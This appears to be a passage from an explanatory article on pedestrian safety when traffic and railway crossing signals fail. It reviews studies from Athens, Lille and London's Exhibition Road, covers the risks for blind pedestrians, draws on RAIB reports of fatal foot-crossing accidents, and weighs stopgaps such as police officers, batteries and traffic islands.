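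Roussou and colleagues also conclude that age and sex affected how long pedestrians took to cross, while the number of vehicles had no effect. Their data could not have shown an effect of vehicles, because a pedestrian phase is defined as one in which no vehicles go through, so the count was always zero.

They say that larger, older or mostly female groups crossed more slowly, based on a comparison of "quick" and "slow" phases. The slow phases lasted 62 seconds on average and had about four pedestrians each, compared with 11 in the quick ones. Most of the slow phases must have been vehicle phases, so the comparison can't show which groups of pedestrians cross more slowly. The difference between phases with and without older people is better evidence, but only about six phases had no older person, and the groups in those phases may just have been small.

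The study does not include the comparison with normal periods planned in its introduction. It also gives no results for two measures of near misses, *time to collision* (how soon a vehicle and a pedestrian would meet if neither changed course or speed) and *post-encroachment time* (the interval between one leaving a spot and the other reaching it). Without the comparison and these results, the study cannot show whether the failure made crossing more dangerous, or even whether people waited longer than they would have at a working light.

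The phase lengths are still useful, and so are the descriptions of people waiting and following one another, although nobody counted how often each happened. The lack of change over the hour is less informative, because most people cross a junction once and leave, with no chance to learn from the experience.

### Is it safer to follow other people?

At working signals, the presence of other people can deter pedestrians from crossing on red. In *Red light violations by pedestrians and other safety-related behaviors at signalized crosswalks*, Dommes, Granié and colleagues (2015) observed 680 people at 15 crossings in Lille, in northern France. One investigator used a dictaphone to record a description of each person's behaviour, and another then asked the person for an interview. Of the 422 who agreed, 32% had crossed on red. The true share may be higher, since people in a hurry were probably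 less willing to be interviewed.

People in groups were less likely to cross on red, with an odds ratio of 0.48. If 40% of people alone crossed on red, for example, about 24% of those in groups would. In Athens, being in a group seems to have had the opposite effect, because one person's move set off the rest. Both results make sense if people copy those around them, since most people at a red light are standing still, while at a dark light there is no agreed moment to go and people follow whoever steps out first. But Dommes and colleagues also cite studies in which groups crossed on red more often.

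Following a faster walker is risky because they may choose a gap that is long enough only for them. Suppose a person who walks at 1.2 metres a second chooses a gap of exactly 13 seconds on the 12-metre road and sets off three seconds into it. Someone who walks at 0.8 metres a second follows two seconds later. When the leader reaches the far kerb and the next car arrives, the follower has covered only 6.4 metres and is in the middle of the road.

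Crossing in a group has one advantage, because drivers can see the group and may stop. Kaparias and Tsonev (2023), in *Pedestrian behaviour in integrated street designs*, cite evidence that drivers are more likely to give way to groups than to people alone. A slow pedestrian who follows others across is therefore safest in the middle of a large group and most at risk at the back of a small one.

#### Who depends on the light?

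In Lille, older people looked at the pedestrian light more often before crossing, ran less, and were more likely to wait on the pavement than in the road. People who had fallen in the street paid more attention to the pedestrians around them. Dommes and colleagues think older people use the signal to compensate for slower walking and weaker sight and hearing. When the signal fails, they have to make the kind of judgement they had relied on it to avoid.

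The odds of having looked at the traffic before crossing were about four times as high for people who crossed on red as for people who waited for green. Those who crossed on red were also less likely to have looked at the light. They already practise judging gaps, so they may cope best when the lights go out. A failure would then be hardest on people who normally obey the signal, though nobody in Lille tested this with the lights off.

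People may also become less cautious the longer they wait. Dommes and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people were more likely to cross on red the longer they had waited for green. At a dark signal, green never comes, so the temptation to cross could be greater. The Athens study did not measure the gaps in traffic that people accepted, so it cannot show whether they accepted shorter gaps as they waited.

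### Does removing signals make people more careful?

Some street designers favour *shared space*, in which pedestrians and vehicles use the same surface with few signals, signs or kerbs. They expect people to take more care when nobody has clear priority. If they are right, people might also take more care when a signal fails, which would offset some of the danger.

Kaparias and Tsonev compared video of London's Exhibition Road, a street of museums and colleges, from before and after a milder version of this redesign. The local authorities moved traffic into a narrower carriageway on one side, removed the kerbs and gave pedestrians more room. At one junction they replaced a two-stage crossing, which had a detour in the middle, with a wide one that went straight across.

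The 1,081 pedestrians in the videos seem to have become more confident rather than more careful. They walked more slowly over the rebuilt crossing, which Kaparias and Tsonev interpret as a sign of comfort. After the redesign, a considerably higher share of people crossed on red or outside the marked area at a nearby crossing that had hardly changed. The researchers warn that this confidence could be dangerous where the old layout remains.

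Drivers may have become more careful instead. Earlier studies of the street found that conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians were less severe after the redesign. But the pedestrian signals at the junction stayed on throughout, so Exhibition Road is not evidence of what happens without them. The later videos also date from October 2011, just after the work finished, when the layout was still new to many people.

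Even a successful shared street would be a poor guide to a power cut, because its designers narrow the carriageway and slow the traffic before they ask people to negotiate. When signals fail, people have to negotiate on a road designed for signals, with drivers who expect to keep moving. In Athens, drivers occupied the junction for most of the hour, and Roussou and colleagues doubt that less formal control would make people there safer.

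### Crossing without sight

Kaparias and Tsonev also acknowledge concerns that streets without kerbs may exclude disabled people. Many blind people use the kerb to find the edge of the road, and many also depend on sound or touch at signals. When the pedestrian light is green, some crossings bleep, and many British ones turn a small metal cone under the push-button box.

A power cut stops a crossing's sounds as well as its lights, and a blind person may not realise that anything is wrong. Silence could mean that the light is still red, that the signal has failed, or that the crossing never had a sound. Some signals tick quietly all the time to help people find the button. A regular user who notices that the ticking has stopped knows there is a fault, much as a sighted person does when the lights are out.

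Blind pedestrians at crossings without audible signals often know the lights have changed when they hear the traffic beside them set off together. When the lights are out and drivers take turns, cars set off one at a time, so blind pedestrians lose this cue.

A blind pedestrian may be unable to tell by listening whether a gap in traffic is long enough to cross, however long they wait. Suppose they need 13 seconds to cross and can hear an approaching car 8 seconds before it arrives. When the road sounds quiet, they know only that no car will arrive in the next 8 seconds. A car at 50 km/h (31 mph) covers 180 metres in 13 seconds, and an idling lorry nearby can easily drown out a car that far away. A slow walker with good sight can wait until they see a long enough gap, but this person has to find help, use another crossing or trust drivers to stop.

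Following other pedestrians by the sound of their footsteps is no safer than following them by sight, and a blind pedestrian may not know how fast the others are moving. The Athens study recorded pedestrians' sex and approximate age but not whether they could see, so it cannot show how blind people managed.

### Railway foot crossings

Car drivers can often stop in time for someone crossing, but train drivers usually cannot. Many British foot crossings have only a gate and a "stop, look and listen" sign. Others have miniature stop lights, which show green when no train is approaching, then turn red and sound an alarm when equipment detects one (IBTimes UK, *UK Investigators Link Driver's Fatal Level Crossing Crash to Misleading Green Light*, 2026).

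When the crossing lights are out of service, pedestrians have to look and listen for trains, as they would at a crossing without lights. Reports by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) show several ways in which looking and listening can fail.

When the lights at a railway crossing are out of service, pedestrians need to see a long way along the track. The train that killed a pedestrian at Pewsey, Wiltshire, in February 2025 was travelling at about 93 mph. At that speed, a train covers about 540 metres in the 13 seconds that the faster walker in the road example needs, and almost 750 metres in the slower walker's 18. If fog hid everything beyond 200 metres, the train would be in view for less than five seconds. Fog contributed to a pedestrian's death at Tibberton, Worcestershire, in 2019. RAIB's *Report 13/2019* (2019) concluded that the pedestrian could not see or hear the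 train early enough to decide safely whether to cross.

At Pewsey, the only warning of a train was its horn, which drivers sounded as they passed a board beside the track. According to RAIB's *Report 05/2026* (2026), the driver sounded the horn, but the pedestrian had hearing loss and probably did not hear it. The board was also further from the crossing than Network Rail's guidance allowed, so the horn was fainter at the crossing.

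One train can also hide another. In April 2022, an 85-year-old woman at Lady Howard crossing in Surrey looked twice towards a second train before she set off, but the first train, which had just passed, blocked her view. RAIB's *Report 01/2023* (2023) adds that Network Rail had judged the risk there unacceptable and had planned and budgeted for miniature stop lights, but had not installed them. Working lights would have been most useful here because they can warn of a train that the walker cannot see.

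Being able to see an approaching train is not always enough for a pedestrian to cross safely. RAIB (2016) found that a pedestrian at Grimston Lane in 2016 could have seen the train in time, even with an extra allowance for his age and health. He was either unaware of it or misjudged how long he needed to cross. At Bourneview, the pedestrian was probably distracted by a phone, and RAIB's *Report 08/2025* (2025) lists the lack of an active warning as a probable cause.

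Some people also cross against working lights. At Johnson's crossing in Hertfordshire in 2012, a pedestrian walked in front of a train despite a red light and an alarm, according to RAIB's *Report 27/2012*. Ten years later, 144 people, mostly students, were waiting to cross at Farnborough North station. They began to cross on green, each holding the gate for the next, according to UKNIP's *A serious accident was probably avoided due to the quick thinking*. The light turned red when about half were over, but the rest kept following the people ahead until an attendant ran out and shut the gate. The train driver braked, and the crossing was clear before the train reached it.

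#### Dark lights and false warnings

The danger of a failure depends on what the lights normally show. Miniature stop lights are green when the line is clear, so a pedestrian who finds them dark can tell that something is wrong. The larger flashing lights at road crossings are dark when no train is coming, so if they fail to come on, the crossing looks the same as when it is safe.

The warning lights at a level crossing in Hoghton, Lancashire, may have been out of service in 2026, when a train hit a car, killing a woman and critically injuring her daughter. UKNIP's *Barriers were raised when a train struck a car* reports investigators' early findings that the barriers were up and the warning lights had not come on. A pedestrian would have had no more warning than the driver. Investigators have not yet explained why the barriers were up and the lights were off.

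Lights can also fail by warning of trains that never come. Residents of east Houston, Texas, said in ABC13 Houston's *Malfunctioning railroad crossing signals in east Houston raise safety concerns* (2026) that this happened often and that some drivers and pedestrians now crossed while the signals were active. The air traffic controllers described earlier kept responding to true alerts despite many false ones, but a controller can check an alert on the radar in seconds. A pedestrian at a crossing may have no idea how long a false warning will last. The Houston reports are residents' impressions and do not show how many people ignored the lights.

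### What can authorities do?

Road authorities often cover signals that will be out of use for some time and put up signs saying they are out of service. This stops people from pressing the button and waiting for a green light that won't come. It doesn't create a gap in traffic, so the slow walker in the earlier example still waits 97 seconds. A blind pedestrian may not find out about the cover or the sign.

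A police officer can create the gap by stopping traffic. If the officer does this once a minute for 18 seconds, someone who arrives at a random moment waits about 30 seconds on average. This hardly helps the faster walker, who would have waited 33 seconds anyway, but it saves the slower one more than a minute. The stops take up 30% of the time vehicles would otherwise have at the crossing. In a blackout there are rarely enough officers for every junction, so the best places to send them are wide, busy roads near hospitals, care homes and similar places, where many people walk slowly.

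Temporary traffic lights can do the same job for longer if they include a pedestrian stage and leave enough time to cross. Some temporary lights at roadworks control only vehicles. Roussou and colleagues recommend backup systems that take over when a signal fails, and the simplest is a battery. A battery also keeps the bleep and the turning cone working, so it is the most useful of these measures for blind people.

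A traffic island in the middle of the road needs no power and lets people cross one half at a time. If the 600 vehicles an hour divide equally between the two directions, a person who walks at 0.8 metres a second needs a gap of only 10.5 seconds to cross each 6-metre half. The mean wait falls from 97 seconds to about 6 on each side, or 13 in total. Kaparias and Tsonev cite a study that linked islands at junctions with far fewer collisions. But on the old Exhibition Road, most people took short cuts round the two-stage crossings, so an island works best on the route people want to take.

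Railways have used similar stopgaps where permanent protection was late. The Independent's *Woman killed at crossing Network Rail knew posed ‘unacceptable’ risk* reported that after the death at Lady Howard, Network Rail put up more signs about second trains and said it would install the lights the following year. Signs may remind people to wait, but they cannot show whether a train is coming. At Farnborough North, Network Rail had provided the attendant and remotely locked gates until it could build a footbridge. The gates could not lock while people held them open, and RAIB found that Network Rail had no plan or training to help the attendant manage the remaining risks.

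Closing a crossing removes the danger there, but it can take a long time. At Chestnut Grove in Nottinghamshire, where the crossing had no lights, risk assessments between 2020 and June 2025 recorded 20 near misses. The county council rejected one application to close the crossing permanently and never acknowledged another, according to Head Topics' *Josh Travis Death RAIB Report Exposes Bureaucracy Failings at Nottinghamshire Crossing*. Network Rail's *Closure of Nottinghamshire footpath crossing* (2025) says that the council later granted an emergency closure, two days after a train killed a 14-year-old boy there in November 2025.

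An authority that closes a crossing also has to consider where people will go instead. The pedestrian who died at Pewsey normally avoided the level crossing by using another route, but Network Rail had temporarily closed access to that route.
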